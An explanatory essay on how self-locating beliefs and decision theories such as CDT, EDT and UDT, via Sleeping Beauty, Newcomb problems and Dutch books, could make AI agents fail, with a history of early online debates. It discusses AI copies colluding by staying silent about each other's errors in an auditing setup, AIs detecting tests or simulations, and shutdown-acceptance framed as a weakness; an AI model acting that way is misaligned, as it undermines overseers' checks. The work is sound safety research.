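# How decision theory and self-locating beliefs can make advanced AI agents fail

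## Self-locating beliefs, decision theories and what counts as a failure

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Usually the agent is uncertain about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug works. But it can also be uncertain about its own place in the world, and philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is a self-locating belief. People seldom have serious doubts of this kind, since each has one body and a fairly continuous memory. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has more reason for doubt, because operators can copy it, pause it, clear its memory or run it inside a simulated environment. If it reasons about its situation, it may have to treat its own location as an open question. Its answer, together with the rule by which it chooses, can lead it to defeat its own goals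 or its designers' intentions.

Suppose a company runs two identical copies of an AI agent, one on a server in Dublin and one in Oslo. Both have read the complete system records and know that exactly two copies are running, what hardware is in each city, and that both copies receive the same inputs. They know every fact about the world as a whole, but neither can tell whether it is the one in Dublin. If the company announces that it will shut down the Dublin server at noon, each copy knows what will happen but not whether it will happen to itself. Reading more will not help, because both copies read the same things.

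David Lewis described the same predicament in 1979 with a story about two gods, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. They know every truth about their world, but neither knows which god he is. John Perry's example from the same year shows why this gap matters for action. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and dealt with his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

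Some philosophers deny that self-locating beliefs explain anything. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that differences in ability explain why people act differently. On their view, when a man's trousers catch fire, he drops and rolls and his friend does not because only he can make that body roll. Their objection is about how to explain behaviour, so it doesn't settle how confident the copy in Dublin should be that it will still be running after noon.

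Philosophers often describe the copies' ignorance using centred worlds. A possible world is one complete way for everything to be, and a centred world is a possible world plus a marker, like the "you are here" arrow on a map, on one individual at one time. The copies know which world is actual but not which centred world. Accommodating this ignorance requires more than the very small change to decision theory that Lewis expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is because the standard rule for learning from evidence, conditionalization, never lets an agent lose a certainty. Yet someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon has to give up that certainty half an hour later, even though they made no mistake. Philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs amending but disagree about how.

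### Sleeping Beauty

Much of that disagreement goes back to a puzzle that Elga (2000) brought to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the coin shows, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday; if it landed heads, she sleeps until the experiment is over. Beauty knows all this in advance, but the wakings feel identical and nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

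Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing unexpected on waking. Thirders answer 1/3. They reason that if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

Elga, a thirder, argued for 1/3 without relying on frequencies. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she could not tell Monday from Tuesday and should find them equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence (degree of belief) in heads should be 1/2. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then, and 1/2 is the right credence in heads for a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed. It follows that heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday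 are equally likely, so her credence in each should be 1/3.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, derives the two answers from two general principles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent reasons as if it were randomly chosen from the observers in its reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it reasons as if it were randomly chosen from all possible observers, which favours worlds that contain more observers in its situation. With SSA, Beauty keeps the probability of each side of the coin at 1/2 and divides it equally among the wakings that side would produce. With SIA, she gives each possible waking the probability of the coin result that would produce it, which is 1/2 in all three cases, and then scales the three numbers to sum to 1.

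| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA (halfer) | SIA (thirder) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Halfers and thirders disagree most sharply over the last row. A halfer who learns that it is Monday becomes 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if it has not yet been tossed. Lewis accepted this. Most thirders find it absurd, but their own view also has a consequence that is hard to accept. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) shows this by raising the number of wakings. If tails means a million further wakings, SIA puts Beauty's credence in heads at 1 in 1,000,002 when she wakes. By the same reasoning, a philosopher could tell physicists to cancel an experiment that would decide between two theories of the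 cosmos, because one theory predicts a trillion times more observers and is therefore about a trillion times likelier. But under SSA, if Beauty is told that it is Monday in the million-waking case, she should be almost certain of heads. Both views can therefore lead to extreme confidence, so the choice between them has to depend on other considerations.

One candidate is the reference class, which SSA needs and SIA does not. Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) introduced SSA while deliberately leaving the class open, and the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* shows how much the choice of class can matter. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates a man in Room 1 whatever the result. If the coin lands heads, it also puts something in Room 2. The man learns that he is in Room 1. If heads would have put another man in Room 2, SSA gives him a credence of 1/3 in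 heads, since on heads he had only an even chance of finding himself in Room 1. If heads would have put a rock there, his credence is 1/2, because he could not have found himself to be a rock. So his credence depends on whether he includes the thing in Room 2 in his reference class, even though he knows he is not that thing. Rocks are easy to leave out, but the chapter's possible borderline cases include chimpanzees, people who have never heard of the experiment, and superintelligent computers.

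AI agents will routinely face borderline cases about whom to count in their reference class, such as older versions of themselves or copies at work on other tasks. The chapter *Observation Selection Theory* in *Anthropic Bias* applies the sampling to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's existence, and lets the reference class vary with what an observer-moment knows. This removes some of the odd results but leaves more to judgement. The chapter also suggests that a mind on faster hardware produces more observer-moments per second. On that view, if the Oslo server ran twice as fast as the Dublin one, each copy should be 2/3 confident that it was in Oslo.

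### Choosing an act

An agent needs a rule for turning its credences and goals into choices, and two such rules dominate the literature. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. The two nearly always agree in everyday life, since an act is usually good news because of what it causes.

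They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise put nothing in it.

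An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. If it takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it takes both, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the box. Whatever probability p it assigns to the million being there, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both are worth exactly $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this, so the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000.

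With these sums, an EDT agent prefers one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the 99% is not essential. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) uses this to argue that real Newcomb problems are feasible, since a predictor could reach modest accuracy from statistical patterns in people's histories, without fantastic technology. Neal argues that taking both boxes is plainly right in such a case. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If a simulated mind has experiences like a real one, nobody facing the boxes can tell whether they are the real chooser or the simulation, so Newcomb's problem becomes a problem of self-location. CDT, which otherwise favors taking both boxes, then leads to one box because the chooser believes they might be the simulation. Suppose the chooser puts even odds on being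 the simulation and cares how much the real person receives. Leaving the thousand behind brings that person $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and costs them $1,000 if not, an average gain of $499,500.

EDT has trouble of its own with the smoking lesion problem. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 to it because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining would not lower its risk of cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already notices its own craving learns nothing more about the lesion from the act. Yudkowsky and Soares use the pair of cases to argue that neither theory does well in every situation.

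Lewis showed that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma against one's own double, and this version matters most for software. Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, it receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent treats the other copy's choice as a fixed fact and defects because defection pays $1,000 more either way. Its copy does the same, so each receives $1,000. An EDT agent takes its own cooperation as strong evidence that its copy is cooperating too, so both cooperate and each receives $1,000,000.

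### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made her prediction, since the commitment would then cause the million to appear. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent prefers to take both boxes. This inconsistency suggests that agents should choose policies instead of individual acts. A policy is a complete plan of what to do in each situation that might arise. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value as judged before the agent learns anything about its own location.

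Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, builds on this idea. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, its beliefs before seeing any evidence, and follows that policy whatever it later observes. Like an EDT agent, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy. The two differ when the agent learns something before it acts. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about their contents. A UDT agent takes only the second box, because agents with that policy are the ones who find it full. In functional decision theory, a closely related proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent asks which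 output of its decision procedure would have the best results wherever that procedure is running.

Sleeping Beauty shows how credences, decision rules and policies fit together. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she simply wants as much money as possible by Wednesday. How much should she pay? On Sunday she can work out the best policy without settling what to believe on waking. Buying at price x loses x if the coin lands heads and gains 2(1 − x) if it lands tails, because then she buys twice. With even odds on the coin, the policy pays as long as x is below 2/3 of a dollar, about 67 cents. The most that she will pay once she is awake depends on both her credence and her decision rule:

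| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| SIA | 67 cents | 80 cents |

A CDT agent counts only the ticket it is being offered, so it pays a price equal to its credence in tails. An EDT agent takes its own purchase as evidence that it also buys at the other waking, so it counts two tickets if the coin landed tails. If it also uses SIA, it counts the second waking twice, once in the credence and once in the winnings. Armstrong notes that an EDT agent with SSA usually acts like a CDT agent with SIA, so behaviour alone is not enough to tell which beliefs an agent holds. The other two combinations, CDT with SSA and EDT with SIA, depart from the Sunday policy, and a bookmaker can exploit this for a guaranteed profit.

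The 67-cent figure also depends on what Beauty wants. If she cared about her average winnings per waking rather than her total, the Sunday calculation would give 50 cents. Armstrong emphasizes this because copies need not care about one another. Two copies that each want "everything for me" have identical code but opposed interests. To say what a duplicated agent should do, we need to know its self-locating beliefs, its decision rule, and how much it cares about its other copies.

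### Why software agents meet these cases literally

Most of these set-ups would require exotic drugs or uncanny predictors if the subject were human, but they are closer to routine for a program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, draws the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, so he can treat it as a machine that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her world is larger than she is, so it can contain copies of her. If two robots have the same source code and history, it is unclear whether one should act as though it controlled both.

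An operator can put a language model agent in Beauty's position, as the amnesia drug does, by clearing its context window (the limited stretch of text that it can take in at once) and restarting it from the same text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) compares the context window to human working memory, and the documents that the model can look up to a store of general knowledge. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme on AI clones of particular people, notes that operators can copy such a clone, keep several versions of it and reset it, and considers agents that know this about themselves. It conjectures that an agent which knows that its operators can undo the consequences of its actions will not, over long periods, behave like one that has to live with them. An earlier version of the framework presented a similar claim as a theorem, but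 the current version withdraws that status.

AI agents are also easier to predict, because people and other programs can read or run their code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. The link between copies of a language model is weaker, though still present, because the copies receive different inputs and many systems add randomness to each answer.

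Suppose an agent can read its own code and work out with certainty that it will take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. Taking the $10 then has probability zero, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 involves division by zero. *Embedded Agency* describes simple agents, built to reason by formal proof, that take the $5 for a similar reason. Such an agent proves that taking the $10 would be worth nothing, and the proof is valid only because the agent then takes the $5.

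### Two standards of failure

An agent that does something odd in one of these cases can count as failing in two ways. It may do badly by its own goals, or it may do something its designers did not intend.

Newcomb's problem shows why it is hard to judge an agent by its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares measure "utility achieved", the average result for an agent that meets the same problem repeatedly, and by that measure agents who take both boxes fail. Defenders of CDT such as James Joyce reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. At the moment of choice, two boxes hold $1,000 more than one, and a person who leaves poorer may still have chosen the best available option. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to evaluate the agent from before the prediction or after it. Neal observes that 57 years of argument have produced no consensus. Anyone who claims that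 an agent has defeated its own goals therefore has to state the vantage point. Some failures count as failures from every vantage point, above all accepting a set of bets that leaves the agent poorer however the coin lands.

Behaviour that fails by an agent's own goals can still be what its designers intended, and vice versa. Suppose that a firm runs two copies of an auditing agent to check each other's work, but that training has left each copy wanting a high score for itself. Suppose also that the scores follow the prisoner's dilemma above, where staying silent about the other copy's errors counts as cooperating and reporting them honestly counts as defecting. Two CDT copies report each other and get 1,000 points each, when they could have had 1,000,000. They do poorly by their own goals, but the firm gets the audit it wanted. Two EDT or UDT copies both stay silent without communicating.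 They get 1,000,000 points each, but the audit is worthless, so improving the agents' decision theory in this way would make them worse auditors.

An agent can also be in the designers' position. *Embedded Agency* discusses agents that build a more intelligent successor to pursue their goals. The original agent decides everything about what it builds, but once the successor is running, its greater intelligence gives it most of the power. The successor may then do very well by its own goals and still be a failure by the original agent's standards.

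## How the early discussions framed the problem

Philosophers had mostly studied these puzzles separately. The people who combined them and applied them to AI did much of that work on internet mailing lists. In March 2001 the economist Robin Hanson announced his essay *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He asked how people should act if their world might be a computer simulation. Films such as *The Matrix* had made the idea popular, but Hanson wrote that he had never seen anyone take it seriously enough to ask how to live with it.

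Hanson started from the standard rule that a decision should rest on a weighted average over the worlds one might be in. If the world could be simulated, and an act would turn out differently in a simulation, that possibility should carry some weight. He imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which someone in the future runs for fun and joins as a guest. The simulation might cover one building for one night. If the guest wandered off into the city, the program might delete the partygoers and fill the streets with people instead. A simulated partygoer who knew this and wanted to survive wouldn't save for retirement, and would try to keep the guest amused and indoors.

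Nobody knows anything so specific about their own world, so Hanson guessed at the simulators' motives from the reasons people run simulations today. He concluded that anyone who might be simulated should, other things equal, live more for the present, be entertaining, and keep famous people interested in them. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, counted 21 "ifs" in the essay and objected that everything depended on what the simulators wanted. Hanson quoted this objection in his reply. Finney had a point, since simulators who wanted drama and simulators who wanted to reward virtue would call for different behaviour. Hanson's advice works only to the extent that the simulators' likely motives favour the same behaviour.

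Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, suggested another approach to the Extropians in *Is this world a computer simulation?* He proposed treating the simulator's behaviour like the laws of physics and looking for loopholes. An agent that believes it is in a simulation could therefore try either to please the simulator or to break out.

Similar arguments appeared on SL4, a mailing list whose members discussed superintelligent AI as a practical project. In December 2001, a thread about the simulation argument turned into a debate about the Singularity Institute's plans. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute to build a safe, or "Friendly", AI. Brian Atkins explained that the institute wanted to build a "seed" AI with a low risk of unfriendliness, which would then decide for itself what to become. He argued that if it stayed Friendly, it would not choose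 to become dangerous. Jeff Bone (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop yet again* that this argument looked circular.

### Copies as a test case

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, belonged to both lists. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* includes his 1997 message to the Extropians, headed "copying related probability question". He later posted under the headings "no need for anthropic reasoning" in 2001 and "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" in 2002. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact of one's own existence and situation.

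In August 2009, Wei Dai introduced what became updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The following month he applied it to thought experiments about a philosopher who tells physicists to cancel their experiment and an absent-minded driver who cannot tell which of two identical junctions he has reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky also posted two puzzles that month, one about copies who abandon their best joint plan once they see new evidence and another about an agent that copies itself to improve its chances in a lottery.

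Copying was a good test because it creates difficulties for the usual approach, in which an agent first works out how likely each situation is and then chooses an act. Dai's proposal removes the first step, as when Beauty decides her ticket price on Sunday. The LessWrong post *another attempt to explain udt* summarised the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

Dai later recalled, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that anthropic reasoning first led him to abandon updating. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) includes Sleeping Beauty, but also the questions of how to choose if all possible worlds exist, how to build an agent that cares about the outside world and not only about its own inputs, and how to act while unsure of a mathematical fact.

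Participants suggested that economists and philosophers had missed this approach because they took human nature as fixed. Economists studying the prisoner's dilemma want to know what people will do, while the LessWrong writers were asking what a program should do if it could rewrite itself and read its opponent's code. The writers also recognized that UDT seemed to remove conflicts between an agent's earlier and later plans but had a large gap. Nobody had a theory of how strongly the outputs of two different programs are linked, so UDT's advice for games between several agents remained unclear.

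### What the early writers thought was at stake

People who hoped to build a safe AI saw this first as a design question. They expected the AI to rewrite its own code, perhaps many times, and wanted to know which decision rule to start it with. In a 2013 conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky explained where he thought errors mattered most. He worried little about a component that only proposes mathematical proofs, because a checker can test each proof regardless of its source. He worried far more about components that set policy or control self-modification, where an error could "twist the future purpose of the system". He also didn't trust testing to find such errors, because a policy may succeed 10,000 times in simulation and then fail in the real world, where situations don't come from the same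 distribution as the simulated ones.

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed about self-modification but doubted that every component needed this much care. He thought an AI with an opaque vision module could probably learn the module's limits and build others like it. Jacob Steinhardt, another AI researcher, argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would be useless as well as unsafe, so ordinary engineering would already rule it out. But their examples were mostly perception and learned skills, where an AI can compare its results with the world. A decision rule is harder to check this way because the AI has to use some decision rule to judge whether a change would be an improvement.

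Others saw a security problem, because an adversary who knows an agent's decision rule may be able to exploit it. Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. If the second player predictably refuses any offer below $9.99, a CDT agent making the proposal treats that policy as fixed and offers $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than keeping nothing. An agent that considers why the other player adopted that policy might refuse to reward it.

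Predictions can also give an adversary control, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in the decision theory part of MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. Suppose an agent would hand over a password if a reliable predictor said it would, and keep the password if she said it wouldn't. Either prediction would come true, so she can get the password by predicting that the agent will hand it over. The agent can defend itself by deciding in advance to keep the password whatever she says, because an accurate predictor could not then announce that it would hand the password over.

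Some writers thought that a weakness an adversary can exploit might also help people facing a hostile AI. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4 that people could deter such an AI by promising to simulate it later, so that it could not be sure it was in the real world. A related proposal is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it doubts that any world is the last. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this, arguing that an AI has many ways to work out that it is not in a simulation and that current systems can often tell when someone is testing them. This is a strong objection to any plan that depends on fooling the AI completely. But by Hanson's averaging argument, even a small doubt could matter if the AI had little to lose by behaving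 well.

### A sign of confusion about agency

MIRI's main published case for studying decision theory was made in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). The paper lists decision theory among four topics that bear on whether an AI will reliably pursue the goals its designers give it. The others are how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should reason when it cannot work out every logical consequence of what it knows, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. This case for decision theory did not depend on any particular attack or trick. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on before smarter-than-human AI existed, that few others were studying, and that would help with safe systems in particular. They also wanted problems that people could not safely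 hand over to an AI.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain the kind of progress they had in mind. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could complete that search, but the description made clear what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked such a description, and that without one nobody could justify much confidence that an AI would behave well outside its tests.

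On this view, the odd recommendations of CDT and EDT are evidence that people do not yet understand what choosing is. Demski and Garrabrant take this view explicitly in *Embedded Agency*. They are interested in the agent that takes $5 instead of $10 because the usual fixes fail even on such a simple problem, not because they expect future machines to get into serious trouble by predicting their own actions.

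One repair is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster because its circuits would be damaged, and it keeps going left for that bad reason. Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. But suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. She may overlook a rare random theft because she could not have predicted it. The agent could learn from this that stealing is profitable, although she would never hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

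UDT does better in some of these cases, such as the following card game. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents, so a UDT agent keeps the card hidden even when it is low.

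Updateless decision theory (UDT) requires an agent to have a prior that already covers every situation it might meet. A real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self may not have planned for its current situation. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a deep difficulty for UDT.

### Casper's "Achilles heels"

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, brought many of these concerns together. It seems natural to assume that humans could never reliably outwit a superintelligent system, since any mistake visible to a human should be visible to the system too. Casper's hypothesis is that such a system could still have lasting flaws in how it makes decisions, and that these would lead it to obviously bad choices in situations an adversary had arranged. An Achilles heel in this sense meets four criteria:

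- **Implantability:** design or training can introduce it.
- **Stability:** it remains in the system over time.
- **Impairment:** it causes failures in niche situations.
- **Subtlety:** it does little or no harm in typical situations.

The survey covers nine weaknesses, starting with corrigibility, which means letting people switch a system off or change its goals. Designers want this, but Casper classes it as a weakness because being shut down usually works against the system's current goals. The survey also includes evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and "updateful" decision-making. An updateful agent replans after each observation, so it cannot stick to a policy that was best beforehand.

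Casper judges decision theories only by which one a utility maximizer would want to commit to in advance. Defenders of CDT reject that standard in Newcomb's problem, so they would not consider taking both boxes a weakness. CDT is harder for them to defend in a game where a predictor who can read the agent's code offers it two boxes. She has put a $1 charge in the box she expects it to choose and $3 in the other. If the agent assigns probability p to her having predicted box A, the expected value under CDT is 3 − 4p dollars for box A and 4p − 1 dollars for box B. These sum to $2, so at least one box always has an expected value of $1 or more. The agent therefore plays, loses $1, and is willing to play again.

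Casper's "insurance" example needs no predictor. It changes the smoking lesion problem so that the lesion harms only people who smoke. An agent that smokes loses $1 if it has the lesion and gains $1 if it doesn't. Over three-quarters of smokers have the lesion, and over three-quarters of non-smokers do not. A CDT agent that initially thinks it probably lacks the lesion decides to smoke. Having smoked, it now thinks it has a more than three-quarters chance of having the lesion, so it accepts a bet that pays 50 cents if it has the lesion and costs $1.50 if it doesn't. With or without the lesion, it ends up 50 cents poorer, when it could have kept its money by neither smoking nor betting.

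These examples show that a clever agent can lose money by following CDT consistently. They do not establish whether a highly capable AI would follow CDT, or keep following it, and Casper acknowledges that advanced systems need not use one coherent decision theory everywhere. Casper says the hypothesis would be refuted by showing that developers could rarely or never build AI of human level or above with such flaws. The subtlety criterion gives some reason to take the hypothesis seriously, because training that rewards good performance on ordinary tasks does little to remove a flaw that those tasks never expose. But an AI that studies its own reasoning might find the flaw anyway.

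### Would a capable AI fix the problem itself?

In a later discussion on LessWrong, Dai recalled why Yudkowsky and others had given decision theory such priority. They feared that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats from distant agents, lose out to rivals that made binding commitments first, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. They therefore wanted to solve decision theory before anyone built a superintelligence. Another participant was surprised, because these failures seemed exotic compared with the risk that an AI would take over. The participant added that an AI clever enough to become superintelligent could presumably notice that its decision rule was exploitable, as the institute's researchers had, and replace it.

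The AI researcher Michael Cohen had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky in 2018. Cohen was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would bring about a good future. He argued that the first such agent could prevent any rival capable of exploiting it from appearing, which he thought any real success would require anyway. Yudkowsky accepted that a CDT agent might be good enough for a first AI with a limited task, provided that it thought only about nearby matters and could not freely modify itself. But he thought its builders would need to understand the better theory to know which limits to impose, much as he would trust a programmer's choice of a simple sorting method more if the programmer also understood the complicated one. Cohen's argument is strongest if one AI gets far ahead of all the others, because several AIs arriving at about the same time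 would have to bargain before any of them was secure.

These failures are also connected to the risk of takeover. If developers rely on copies of an AI to check each other's work, a decision rule that leads the copies to stay silent, as in the auditing example, could weaken one of the defences against a takeover.

Whether AI agents would repair a flawed decision theory themselves depends largely on whether intelligent agents would converge on one decision theory. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought a decision theory was more like a set of values, which an agent has no reason to give up just because it becomes more intelligent. Others compared it to probability theory, in which agents with different starting beliefs usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, unless one of them initially gave the truth zero probability. Yudkowsky expected a CDT agent to turn itself into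 something other than an FDT agent, so he did not think self-improvement would remove the need to choose a good starting point.

Dai thought an AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, but he worried that it might do the philosophy badly. He thought it was less likely to settle on causal decision theory (CDT) than to make a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains by committing itself to accept only a deal heavily in its own favor. In 2012 Yudkowsky had argued against leaving such questions to an AI at all. He wrote that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the answer, so he would not trust a program that supposedly needed a thousand years of computing time to solve free will.

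Dai has since become less confident that UDT is the answer. He wrote that it looked like a clear advance in the early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once. He later stopped most of his work on decision theory and turned to how philosophy makes progress at all. More recently, he has said that he would like philosophers to begin by making the hard problems of AI safety easier for AI researchers, decision makers and the public to recognize, not necessarily by attacking those problems directly.

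## Guaranteed losses for agents that may be woken or copied more than once

Casper's survey also lists self-locating beliefs among the possible weaknesses of an AI system, because a bookmaker can exploit some of them for a guaranteed profit. The bookmaker uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time because each looks profitable, but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers built Dutch books for Sleeping Beauty to try to settle whether halfers or thirders were right. They found that both halfers and thirders may be sure to lose money under one decision rule but safe under another.

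### A halfer who uses CDT

The best-known Dutch book comes from Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*. A bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With the stakes that Casper uses, her gains and losses are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$13 | +$16 |
| Bet on waking on Monday | +$11 | −$9 |
| Bet on waking on Tuesday | no bet | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

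The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so Beauty accepts it whatever her views on self-location. When she wakes, a halfer thinks heads and tails are equally likely. If she also uses CDT, she considers only the current bet, which is worth half of $11 minus half of $9, or $1, so she accepts. But if the coin landed tails, she makes and loses this bet twice. Together with the Sunday bet, she loses $2 overall whether the coin landed heads or tails.

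In Hitchcock's version, the agent wins or loses $15 on the Sunday bet and $10 on the bet at each waking, for a certain loss of $5. A halfer is indifferent to those bets, so the philosopher Rachael Briggs added a sweetener to make the halfer strictly prefer them. A sweetener of $1 (doubled for heads on Sunday) gives the figures in the table.

Hitchcock took this as an argument for 1/3. A thirder who uses CDT values the waking bet at a third of $11 minus two-thirds of $9, or −$2.33, and refuses it. But a halfer who uses EDT refuses it too. She counts the $9 loss at both wakings if the coin lands tails, so she values the bet at half of $11 minus half of $18, or −$3.50. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, therefore looked for a different Dutch book that would support 1/3.

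### How a thirder who uses EDT counts tails twice

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why these two agents agree. Suppose the coin result w has probability P(w) on Sunday and leads to N(w) wakings, and that a bet pays X(w) each time Beauty makes it. On Sunday, the policy of always accepting is worth the sum of P(w) × N(w) × X(w) over all results. An EDT halfer computes the same sum when she wakes, because she multiplies the payoff by the number of wakings. A CDT thirder counts only one payoff but weights each probability by the number of wakings. Her total differs only by a constant factor, so she accepts and refuses the same bets.

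A CDT halfer ignores N(w), while a thirder who uses EDT counts it twice. She considers tails twice as likely as heads because it brings two wakings, and she then also credits it with two payoffs. This is why the first agent offered too little for the $1 ticket on tails and the second offered too much. The error grows with the number of wakings. If tails meant ten wakings, the most the ticket would be worth, judged on Sunday, is about 91 cents, but the CDT halfer would still pay at most 50 cents and the EDT thirder would pay up to 99.

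Briggs also built a Dutch book against the EDT thirder. With the same $1 sweetener, Beauty gains $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails in the Sunday bet. Each waking bet costs her $19 on heads and pays $6 on tails. When she wakes, she assigns a one-third chance to losing $19 and a two-thirds chance to winning $6 twice. She accepts because her expected gain is $1.67. Her total is 17 − 19 on heads and −14 + 12 on tails, so she loses $2 either way. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, concluded that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists should favour halfing.

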